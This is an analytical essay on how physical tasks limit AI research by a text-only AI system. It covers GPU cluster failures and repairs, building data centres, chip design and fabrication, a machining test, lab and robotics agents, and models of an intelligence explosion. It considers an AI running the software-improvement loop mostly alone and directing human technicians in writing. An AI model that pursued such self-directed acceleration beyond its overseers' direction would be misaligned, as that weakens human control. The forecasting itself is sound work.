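ByteDance keeps even fewer machines on standby. It estimates how many could fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which is four for 1,024 machines. Four are enough only because ByteDance keeps refilling the pool.

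Lablup's cluster had 63 servers, and the training job needed 60 of them at the same time, which left three spares. These were often unavailable because operators kept suspect servers out of the job by giving them small tasks. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the GPU software licences, and automatic restarts failed for hours because too few servers could join. The physical repair was already finished, so the remaining work could be done entirely through text.

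Software can also reduce the training time lost to each failure. Salpekar and colleagues split a run of about 98,000 GPUs into groups, so that a failure stops only one group. This cut the stall after each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%, without technicians working any faster.

How long a cluster could last without repairs depends mostly on how many failures are permanent. The table assumes eight GPUs per server, independent failures at a constant rate per surviving server, and training software that can use whatever servers remain.

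| Servers lost | If all hardware interruptions are permanent (37 a day at first) | If one interruption in seven is permanent (6.5 a day at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 19 days |
| 5% | 17 days | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 6 to 7 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 3 to 4 years |

IBM's rates fall in between, with 10% of servers lost after two to five months. So a cluster with 5% spares could probably keep a training run at full size for a few weeks to a few months. The run could continue at a reduced size for much longer, and the cluster might still do useful research after losing half its servers.

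This calculation underestimates the effect of failures in shared equipment. A failed network switch can cut off dozens of servers, and a failed cooling pump might shut down a whole row. Wan and colleagues plan for a switch failure that disables 32 machines at once. Operators usually install backups for pumps and power supplies, but if nobody repaired the first failure, a second could shut down everything that depends on them. I'd guess that a large unattended data centre would lose substantial capacity to problems like these before individual GPU failures disabled half its servers.

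*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes the one real test of running servers without repairs, Project Natick, in which Microsoft sealed servers in a capsule on the seabed for two years. Less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in comparable facilities on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere inside and the absence of people, who bump into equipment and pull out the wrong cables. The result probably doesn't carry over directly to densely packed AI chips, which run hotter and seem to fail much more often than the ordinary servers in the capsule. But it suggests that some repairs in a normal data centre are needed because people work there.

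### Technicians and robots

Repairs are only part of a technician's job. Technicians also unpack and install new racks, run and label cables, check for leaks in liquid cooling, replace filters, and service pumps and backup generators. Much of this work happens when a cluster is new or growing, so it doesn't appear in failure records. Cooling, for instance, caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, perhaps because people maintain the equipment before it breaks.

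Published staffing figures are sparse and usually cover a whole site. When Meta announced a large data centre in Louisiana in December 2024, it planned for about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 permanent jobs. The permanent jobs would presumably include guards, managers and engineers, so only some of them would involve handling servers.

Robots had taken over very little of this work by late 2026. Some four-legged robots patrol data centres as guards (Angelo, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, 2026), and "tugger" robots move heavy racks at Meta (Sheera, *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*, 2026), but neither job involves repairing servers.

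Meta is also testing robots for work much closer to step 6. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting, lists swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. According to tbreak, the robots in these trials were slower than technicians and had to stop to recharge, and Meta had announced no timetable for using them more widely.

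Speed matters less here than on an assembly line. If spares keep the run going, a robot that takes three hours to replace a cable may be good enough, provided it doesn't damage anything. A text-only system could send the robot a written work order, as it would a technician, and the robot's own software would handle vision and movement.

A Meta employee reportedly thought the cable-handling robots could, if successful, do up to 80% of what some technicians do now, though Techstrong IT notes this was not an official projection. Meta says its expansion requires more skilled employees, and it has started a programme to train thousands of people a year in electrical and mechanical work. Both claims could be right, since many of the trainees may build new sites rather than maintain old ones.

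### Building a new cluster

Spares can cover for slow repairs, but they can't add capacity beyond what somebody has already built. Rough waiting times for a large new site in the United States, based on conditions in 2024 and 2025, look like this:

| What the site needs | Typical wait | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to more than a year | Permits and local opposition |
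| Grid connection | One to seven years | Utility studies, queues, and new lines or substations |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Two years or more, unless ordered early | Equipment |
| Building, cooling and electrical work | One to two years | Labour, especially electricians |
| Racks, cabling and testing | Weeks to months | Labour and chip deliveries |

Many of these waits overlap, so the total is usually close to the longest one, which is often the wait for power. In 2024, the utility Dominion Energy warned that some large data centres in Virginia might wait up to seven years for a connection. In 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about two and a half years.

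Companies can build much faster when they avoid the slowest steps. xAI said that it took 122 days to build its first 100,000-GPU cluster in Memphis, in 2024. It used an existing factory instead of putting up a new building, and it brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The turbines led to a dispute with environmental groups, which objected that many of them were running without permits. A data centre for OpenAI on a new site in Abilene, Texas, took longer. Construction began in June 2024, the first Nvidia racks arrived about a year later, and early workloads were running by September 2025.

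A text-only system could help with much of this work. Permit applications, electrical designs, construction schedules and equipment orders are all documents, and so are most of the studies that a utility carries out before it connects a new customer. If a study takes a year because the utility has too few engineers, automating their calculations could save months, but it would save very little if the delay comes from legally required public consultation. A better order form also wouldn't speed up delivery of a transformer from a factory that is already fully booked.

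Testing a finished cluster is easier to speed up. When Google used its diagnostic model on new machines, the time needed to bring enough of them up to standard fell by 28.3% for GPUs and 25.1% for TPUs. On Lablup's new cluster, loading the training data at first took more than eight hours, a delay that hadn't appeared in tests on two to four servers. Engineers from several companies compared their logs and found that 60 servers were overwhelming the storage system with small requests. They cut the time to less than eight minutes by changing software and how the data was split into files, without new hardware.

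## Case studies of chip making, laboratory work and robotics

Software fixes like Lablup's get more work out of a cluster but don't add chips to it. To get better chips, materials or robots, somebody has to build a physical object and test it. Most of the preparation and much of the later analysis happen in text. The physical trial in between can take minutes or months, which affects how much a text-only system loses by not running it.

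### How a new AI chip comes to exist

In June, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a processor for running finished language models. Enough dates are public to reconstruct roughly how long its development took. A new chip goes through about seven stages:

1. **Architecture (text).** Engineers decide how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They compare the options in simulations. OpenAI based its choices on how its own models use hardware.
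2. **Circuit description (text).** They describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks much like ordinary code. A line might specify that the chip adds two numbers at every tick of its clock.
3. **Layout (structured data).** Programs turn the description into billions of transistors and wires with exact positions. Engineers control these programs with scripts and read the reports, which might list a signal that arrives 12 trillionths of a second late. OpenAI credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation", which normally includes this stage.
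4. **Checking (text).** Simulations and mathematical proofs test whether the circuits do what the specification requires, and other programs compare the layout with the factory's rules. The company then sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.
5. **Manufacture (physical).** The factory builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers, in more than a thousand steps that typically take around three months for an advanced chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the manufacturer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, and the process as its 3nm one.
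6. **First tests (mixed).** Technicians mount the returned chip on a board and connect power, cooling and instruments. After that, testing mostly means running programs and reading numbers. Finding a physical defect may require cutting a chip open and looking at it under an electron microscope.
7. **Volume production (physical).** The factory works to raise the share of chips that function, and other firms build them into boards and racks. Celestica does this for Jalapeño.

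OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months, but they start from when the first team members were hired in mid-2024. Both are shorter than the usual time for designing such a chip from scratch, which is one and a half to two years according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*.

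Together, these dates put tape-out in about autumn 2025. OpenAI had samples running in its lab when it announced the chip on 24 June 2026, and it planned the first deployment for the end of that year.

| Period | Rough length | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring to initial design | 7 months | Recruiting and planning |
| Initial design to tape-out | 9 months | Text and structured data |
| Tape-out to announced working samples | Up to 8 months | Mostly physical |
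| Announced samples to planned deployment | 6 months | Physical, with testing and software |

These lengths could be off by a couple of months, and OpenAI may have had working samples for a while before it announced them. But the period after tape-out was clearly longer than the nine months of design. If an AI had finished the design in a day, OpenAI would still have waited about a year for usable chips.

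Better checking on a computer before tape-out can shorten the physical part by catching faults that nobody would otherwise notice until the first tests. Such a fault may force the company to correct the design and have the chip made again, which adds months.

### What AI has done in chip design

By late 2026, AI had contributed to most of the design stages. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published on 18 November, OpenAI reports that its models improved several RISC-V cores and optimised circuits that went into Jalapeño. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out, and a core is the part that carries them out. The company also used a model to design a core from a specification.

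The same post covers OpenAI's collaboration with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, adds that the work allegedly cut a year of chip development to less than five months, and that OpenAI's models are also helping with AMD's new CPUs.

PPA stands for power, performance and area. Engineers can usually trade one for another, for example by using more area to gain speed, so a gain of up to 14% doesn't necessarily mean the GPU runs 14% faster. Since the GPU hasn't come out yet, the figure presumably comes from design software, and engineers will have to confirm it on finished chips. Still, it is a large gain on a design that experienced engineers had already worked on.

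Jalapeño's nine-month schedule is weaker evidence of what AI can do. OpenAI used its models for parts of the design and optimisation, but Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom also saves time by reusing logic from earlier chips. It is unclear how much of the speed came from each.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the finished Jalapeño chip serves more AI work per unit of power and also returns responses faster, while existing hardware often has to trade one for the other. These results are for the whole chip and the system around it, so they don't show how much the AI-assisted design work contributed.

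OpenAI's models can take images, so none of these results is a direct test of a text-only system. Chip designers look at pictures, such as coloured maps that show where the wiring is too crowded, but the numbers behind the pictures are available as text, as they are for loss curves. Companies are making chip design software easier for AI to use. In September, Synopsys (2026), one of the largest suppliers of this software, announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and a chip design model called GPT-Synopsys.

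AMD's experience in 2026 suggests that a better design doesn't make production easy. In July, four months before the news about AMD's upcoming GPU, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) called the start of volume production for the company's MI455X chips and Helios racks "Production Ramp Hell".

### Running a factory and developing a process

Advanced chip factories are among the most automated in the world. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, software routes each batch, and the machines load their settings from a database. During normal production, people rarely handle wafers and mostly service machines and investigate measurements that have drifted. Since software already sends the commands, a text-only system could take over much of the scheduling and monitoring without new equipment.

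This works because the factory repeats the same steps many thousands of times. But when engineers develop a new process, they don't yet know what the steps should be. In etching, for example, a machine uses electrically charged gas to cut narrow holes into a wafer. Engineers choose the gas flows, pressure, temperature, power and duration, all of which interact. More power might cut faster but make the hole too wide at the top. Lower pressure might correct the width but slow the cut again. After each trial, the engineers slice through a test wafer, measure the holes under an electron microscope, and choose new settings.

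A trial of one step may take only days. But a hole with the right shape can still produce a transistor that leaks current, and engineers may not discover the leak until weeks later, after the wafer has been through many more steps. Ten six-week rounds would take more than a year. Factories save time by trying different settings on several wafers at once, but they need each round's results to plan the next one properly.

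A text-only system might be good at choosing process settings. In a 2023 study, Lam Research, which makes etching machines, had engineers and optimisation algorithms compete to develop a simulated etching process at the lowest cost. The engineers did better early on, but the algorithms were far more efficient once the settings were close to the target. When engineers started the work and an algorithm finished it, the cost was about half that of engineers working alone. The algorithms began with no knowledge of etching, so a language model that has read the literature might need less human help at the start. In a real factory, the model would still have to wait for wafers to be processed, as engineers do.

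A text-only system would also lack know-how that nobody has written down. Intel's Copy Exactly policy required each new factory to duplicate an existing one, down to details such as the length of pipes. The policy makes sense only if engineers can't tell which details matter, because otherwise they would write those down and ignore the rest.

### Planning how to make a brass part

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) tests how models handle this kind of knowledge in a much simpler manufacturing task. It asks them for a detailed written plan to make a small brass part using a computer-controlled lathe, which spins the part against a cutting tool, and a mill, which moves a spinning tool over the part. Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket engine parts, expects most machinists in a prototype shop to find the job routine.

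Most models failed before they got to the machining. They missed holes and flat surfaces in the picture of the part, or added features that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It identified most of the major features in about one attempt out of four, which made it possible to judge its plan separately from its eyesight. The plan had several serious errors:

- The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, so it would probably bend or vibrate against the tool. Gemini didn't notice the risk. When Karvonen asked about it, the model recommended a standard support that could make such a thin part bow.
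- Gemini wanted to clamp one end of the part, machine some features, then rotate the whole clamp to drill a hole near that end. The clamp would still have covered the place where the hole had to go.
- It sometimes treated a small starter hole as optional. Without one, the drill can slide off a curved surface and break.

Karvonen's own approach is to start with a brass bar about four times as thick as the finished part and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass. The thick bar supports the part during the cut. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, and machinists tend to learn the exception from a mentor.

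One reply to the test was that AI companies could fix these failures with better training data. They could generate many three-dimensional models of parts, render pictures of them, and train on the pictures together with exact descriptions. They could also record machinists at work. This might well solve the vision problem, but Karvonen is less sure that it would teach mechanical reasoning. Software can simulate most computer-controlled cutting accurately, but many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation. Real trials are slow and can wreck expensive machines, and some defects appear only years later. Video also wouldn't capture some of what machinists feel, such as a step of a thousandth of an inch under a fingertip.

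Karvonen has repeated the test on newer models, including Claude Fable 5. The newer models are somewhat better at identifying the part's features, although none does so consistently, and their mechanical reasoning has barely improved. A DeepSeek model identified both flat surfaces, but its plan was to drill a sideways hole along the length of the part. The plan from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was to clamp 2.2 inches of the part and then trim it to 2.000 inches, which would have put the cut 0.2 inches inside the clamp.

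Anyone could catch that last mistake by subtracting one number from the other, so it is not a perception barrier. A text-only system could in principle avoid it, though today's models with vision make it. Karvonen also asked for a written plan, which is a harder test than an agent would face in practice. An agent with a command line could run its plan through simulation software, get a report of the collision in text, and revise the plan. This is an informal test of one part, graded by one person, but the lack of improvement is striking given how much the same models have improved at code.

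### Laboratory experiments

AI R&D needs laboratories mainly for future hardware, such as new memory, optical links between chips, and materials that carry heat away faster. Laboratories are far less automated than factories. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* estimates that 8,000 to 10,000 distinct scientific instruments are in use, of which only a few hundred have automated versions. That is roughly 2% to 6%. Machines could probably do a larger share of actual laboratory work, since manufacturers have the most reason to automate the instruments people use most.

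Cost explains part of the gap. Michelle Lee, who runs the laboratory robotics company Medra AI, told Nautilus that an automated centrifuge costs $80,000 and a normal one $2,000, and that the difference is mostly software. A university might not be able to justify the higher price, but a company that spends billions on chips easily could.

Unexpected events are harder to deal with. Most laboratory automation follows a fixed sequence, so a stuck cap or a misplaced tube can stop it. Lee's company wants to use general-purpose robot arms that adapt to such problems and operate ordinary instruments. How soon this will work is disputed. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, called Lee's plan to switch to humanoid robots within three years "science fiction", and Lee then estimated that full human dexterity was five to ten years away. However, the company Physical Intelligence completed a set of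 dexterity tasks, including turning a sock inside out, in only three months. The roboticist who chose the tasks had expected some of them to take a year or more. The company's robots used ordinary cameras and simple grippers, with no sense of touch.

The obstacles differ between the kinds of experiments that matter for AI hardware:

- **Materials.** In 2023, an automated laboratory at Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. Other chemists then examined the data and argued that the software had misread many of the measurements and that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. The robots had done their job, and the dispute was over the analysis, which used data a text-only system could also process.
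- **Optics.** Connecting an optical fibre to a chip can require positioning it to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. Machines already do this by moving the fibre slightly and measuring how much light gets through. A text-only system could control the process, because the reading is a number and the movement is a command. Building a new optical setup by hand is much harder to reduce to numbers.
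- **Memory.** A new memory design has to go through a chip factory, with the same wait for wafers as any other chip. Engineers then have to find out whether it keeps its data for years. They speed this up by heating the memory, but standard tests often still last 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

### Robotics research

In robotics, physical trials produce the data researchers need. *SEAR*, an October 2026 study of AI agents that try to improve robots, includes a text-only model with tools that translate images for it, a comparison missing from most research on vision.

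*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 330 simulated robot tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Each agent wrote a program to control the robot, ran it, found out what went wrong, and revised it. All the agents had a tool that outlines a named object in an image, along with depth measurements that give the object's position in space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash couldn't view images, so it relied on these tools.

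On the hardest group of tasks, DeepSeek, the text-only model, succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has vision and the same score on an index of general capability. DeepSeek was 12.1 and 6.0 percentage points behind Gemini on two easier groups. Results varied a lot between runs, so it is safest to treat the two models as roughly equal. When no model could reuse code from earlier tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol came second of the five models on every group. It never opened an image directly, although it could have.

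Vision matters less here than one might expect because most failures involved gripping. In simulated attempts where the program recorded the gripper's width on closing, the gripper had closed on nothing in 78% of the failures and 18% of the successes. A program can detect an empty grip from that width alone. The text-only model was at a disadvantage when the outlining tool missed an object, because it had no other way to find the object. Models that looked at images used them mainly to work out why something had failed.

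Agents also did a kind of robotics research in simulation, by training a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Claude Opus 5 collected examples from its own control programs, selected the useful ones, trained the model, and decided what to try next. On one group of household tasks, the trained model succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the programs. On the hardest group, it succeeded 47.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the programs, largely because a slower simulator produced about a seventh as many examples per hour. Within that group, the model's success rate was 20.8% on tasks with fewer than 50 successful examples and 94.0% on tasks with at least 300.

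Real robots are slower still. Wang and colleagues tested agents on a two-armed robot, where a typical attempt by a finished program took 3.8 minutes. If 40% of attempts succeeded, 300 successes on one task would take about two days of continuous operation, not counting time spent putting objects back. More robots would speed this up, but people would have to buy, install and maintain them.

The agents practised each physical task for up to 12 hours and learned to reset the scene themselves, so they needed little help during practice, though they wore through the gripper pads. A person arranged the objects for the final test, which exposed a weakness in how the agents had practised. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into position, the block started more than 90 degrees from its target angle in only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts, but in 6 of the 10 test arrangements. Opus 5 scored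 40% on the test.

Wang and colleagues examined all 116 failed or partly successful attempts in the physical tests. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule that the agent had set for itself, often after a single bad experience. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, decided that the arm could reach only 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres. These failures show poor judgement about evidence, much like those in the studies of open-ended AI research.

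One result from the physical tests suggests that sight can help a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose each movement live, looking at about one new image per movement, and 41% when it wrote a program in advance. In at least 9 of 25 live attempts, it used a new image to notice and correct a mistake. But Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way, because it mostly wrote scripts even when it could act live. No text-only model took part in the physical tests, so it isn't clear how much of Astra's gain could have come from a stream of object positions instead of images.

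### Directing people in writing

The main objection to treating any of this as a limit is that a text-only system can ask people in writing to do the physical work. Chip companies already work this way when they send TSMC a design file and get chips back without their own engineers operating the factory's machines.

Written instructions are good for conveying dimensions, settings, part numbers, the order of steps, and what counts as success. They work best when the person following them already has the skill. A text-only system could get Karvonen's brass part made without a good machining plan by sending a drawing to a machine shop and letting the machinist work out how to hold the part. Its poor mechanical reasoning would matter mainly if it designed something impractical to make.

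Instructions are less useful for teaching the skill itself. A Harvard graduate student who has performed hundreds of brain operations on mice told Nautilus that people can't really explain how they find the right spot. Lee described training a laboratory assistant as watching and interrupting: "Wait, stop. Try that again." A text-only system can't watch, so it would have to rely on the novice, who may not know what to report.

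Two cases outside AI suggest that written instructions may not be enough to reproduce advanced technology. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory that relied only on written sources got one to work, and the ones that succeeded had personal contact with people who had built one. Decades later, when TSMC built its first factory in Arizona, it had all of its own documentation but still brought in experienced workers from Taiwan and sent American engineers there for training.

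Both cases differ somewhat from working under an AI. Collins's scientists read papers, whereas an AI could answer a technician's questions within seconds at any hour and remember every earlier problem. The technician could also send measurements, or a photograph that a translation tool could describe in words. This would probably recover much of what papers leave out, but it wouldn't help with a detail that neither side thought to mention.

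The delay from exchanging messages depends on how often the work needs a new decision. The figures below are illustrative:

| Task | Rounds | Physical work per round | Wait for messages per round | Total without waits | Total with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning optical parts by hand | 20 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Machining a prototype part | 3 | 1 day | 1 hour | 3 days | 3 days 3 hours |
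| Developing one step of a chip process | 10 | 6 weeks | 1 day | 60 weeks | About 61 weeks |

Messages make the optical task more than eight times slower, but a sensible system would tell the technician to keep adjusting until the light reading stopped rising, which needs only one message. In chip development, messages add little time because almost all of the time goes into processing wafers. Lost information could cause much longer delays. If a technician notices a faint haze on a wafer but doesn't mention it, and the system needs two extra rounds to find the cause, the omission adds 12 weeks.

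## What the remaining physical work implies for timelines

A twelve-week delay in developing a chip process slows AI progress only if important work has to wait for the chips. Researchers can keep improving software on existing hardware in the meantime. Estimating how much the physical steps slow progress therefore requires a model of how the rest of the work depends on them. Forecasters disagree more about that dependence than about which tasks are physical.

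### A first estimate

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applied to code review, gives a first estimate. Take a job that used to take one year. Suppose a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs *k* times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 5% of a one-year project stays at its current speed and the rest runs ten times faster, the slow part takes 0.05 years and the rest takes 0.095. The total is 0.145 years, a 6.9-fold speed-up. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't take less than 0.05 years, so the speed-up can't exceed 20-fold.

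| Share at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

When AI cannot speed up a large share of the work, making it faster soon adds little to the overall speed-up. If that share is 20%, an AI that does the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6, and one that does it 100 times faster by a factor of only 4.8.

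Nobody knows the value of *s* for AI R&D. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about knowledge work in general. Published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, which could differ greatly from the minimum the work requires. If researchers spend a fifth of the week in meetings, a time survey would suggest that *s* is at least 20%, but a team of AI agents might not need the meetings. Surveys of AI companies could also underestimate *s*, because they leave out the people who build the chips.

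### Physical work that happens in parallel

The formula assumes that every step waits for the one before it, but much of the physical work in AI R&D happens alongside the software work. Suppose a project needs 95 days of software work and 5 days of cluster repairs. If the software work stops during repairs, doing it ten times faster shortens the project from 100 days to 14.5. If spare servers keep the software work going during repairs, the same speedup shortens the project from 95 days to 9.5.

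The cluster would also need fewer repairs in those 9.5 days. Hardware failures depend mainly on how many machines are running and for how long, not on how much researchers learn from them. At the same failure rate, a project that takes a tenth of the time needs a tenth of the repairs, which here is about half a day of work. Repair time per result therefore shrinks as research gets faster, so it is a mistake to hold it fixed at 5% of the original project time.

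Every new chip design has to go through a factory, however quickly the designers finished it. Running ten times as many similar experiments also takes ten times as much processor time. Better software can make up for part of a hardware shortage, for example if a new training method gives the same result with half the processor time. The main disagreement about AI progress on existing hardware is over how much of the shortage software can make up for.

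### A model in which software can replace some hardware

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Tom Davidson applies the function to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

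Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and *a* is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily L can replace K. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and if K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, Y approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). When ρ is 0, there is no ceiling.

Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1 and *a* equals *s*. In the next table, the weight on the fixed input stays at 20% and only the exponent varies.

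| ρ | 10 times the research labour | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 4.9 | 20 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 5.8 | 97 | 3,125 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 251 | None |

The four exponents give speed-ups between 3.6 and 6.3 with ten times the labour, but between 5 and 251 with a thousand times the labour. People who disagree about ρ could therefore agree about the next year or two and still expect very different speed-ups after that. For the same reason, data from the early stages of automation won't help much in estimating ρ.

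The available estimates of ρ are poor. According to Davidson, estimates from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on the two inputs, these give ceilings from about 2 to about 100. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates substitution at AI companies directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in one version of the CES function, and as complements in a second version that allows for the growing size of leading models. The result therefore depends on what counts as a useful experiment.

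### Three feedback loops

The fixed input doesn't stay fixed forever, because AI can also help make more and better hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for post-training | About 50% |
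| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and build up a stock | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Acceleration here means that each advance of a given size comes sooner than the last. The probabilities are the three researchers' own judgements and set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The probabilities are higher for the slower loops partly because a doubling of research effort has historically improved hardware more than software. Doubling all hardware R&D inputs came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, while doubling software research effort came with an estimated 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

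A text-only system could run the software loop more or less alone, given a working cluster and someone to maintain it. Its own models might do worse on research into images or video, but the loop doesn't require progress in those areas.

Davidson and colleagues also classify chip technology as "virtual", because they define it as the thinking done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A text-only system could do most of that thinking, but the researchers note that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, so it would still need the existing factories and their staff to make test wafers and report the results. Davidson and colleagues expect factories to be able to start on a new design within weeks, whereas OpenAI's Jalapeño chip needed about a year between the finished design and its planned deployment.

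The third loop includes mining, transport, construction and factory work. A text-only system could plan and schedule this work but would need people or robots to carry out nearly every step. If people did the work, the supply of labour would limit how fast the loop could grow, because making more chips doesn't increase the number of electricians. If robots did it, factories could make more robots to build further factories, which is the main reason to expect this loop to accelerate.

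### How far existing hardware could take AI

People who expect very fast progress think the software loop could do a great deal before the other two begin. Davidson thinks the economic estimates of ρ exaggerate the compute bottleneck because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI might multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

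Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, so efficiency gains don't allow more of them. Davidson answers that the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a decent argument, but AI companies also hired many more researchers over that decade, which could have hidden a slowdown.

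Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. Part of the argument is that a lower value would imply a ceiling Davidson finds implausibly low, so someone who finds a ceiling of 5 or 10 believable has less reason to accept the estimate. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as if they were extra processors.

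*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a less favourable estimate. It gives compute about two thirds of the weight in producing software progress. If compute stays fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so the returns to research fall about threefold. That takes them below 1, the threshold under which each round of improvement comes more slowly than the last. The post proposes experiments to test such assumptions, including giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. A company could do this fairly easily, and the results would be much better evidence than historical data in which labour and compute grew together.

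### Redwood's estimate

A forecaster also needs to know how a given amount of help from AI affects overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a simple way to work this out, starting from "serial labour acceleration". A value of 4 means that a company's AI tools are as useful to it as having all its staff work four times faster, at everything from coding to meetings, without AI.

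Redwood, an AI safety research group, assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the processors available for experiments. It also assumes that better algorithms drive two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't affect, drive the other third. Under these assumptions, making labour 5.3 times faster with the same compute would make algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster and double the overall pace (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2).

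The result depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would change the requirement to about 21 and 3.7 respectively. By Redwood's reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a requirement of around 8. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Its staff survey had suggested a fourfold gain, so the requirement could be 40, but Redwood doubts that the survey measured serial labour acceleration. Redwood guessed at the time that AI was accelerating Anthropic's labour by a factor of only about 1.55, which in this model makes overall progress 18% faster.

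The same model gives a rough estimate of how much hardware failures would slow research. If a text-only system couldn't get any repairs and lost 10% of its processors, algorithmic progress would slow by less than 5%. Losing half of them would slow it by 27%. But if research were close to a compute ceiling, as in the upper rows of the CES table, losing half the processors would slow it by about half. Repairs therefore matter more as AI labour becomes more abundant.

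### Evidence from 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

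Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The compute bottleneck debate is about whether it compounds. A doubling is compatible with every row of the CES table, including the one with a ceiling of 5.

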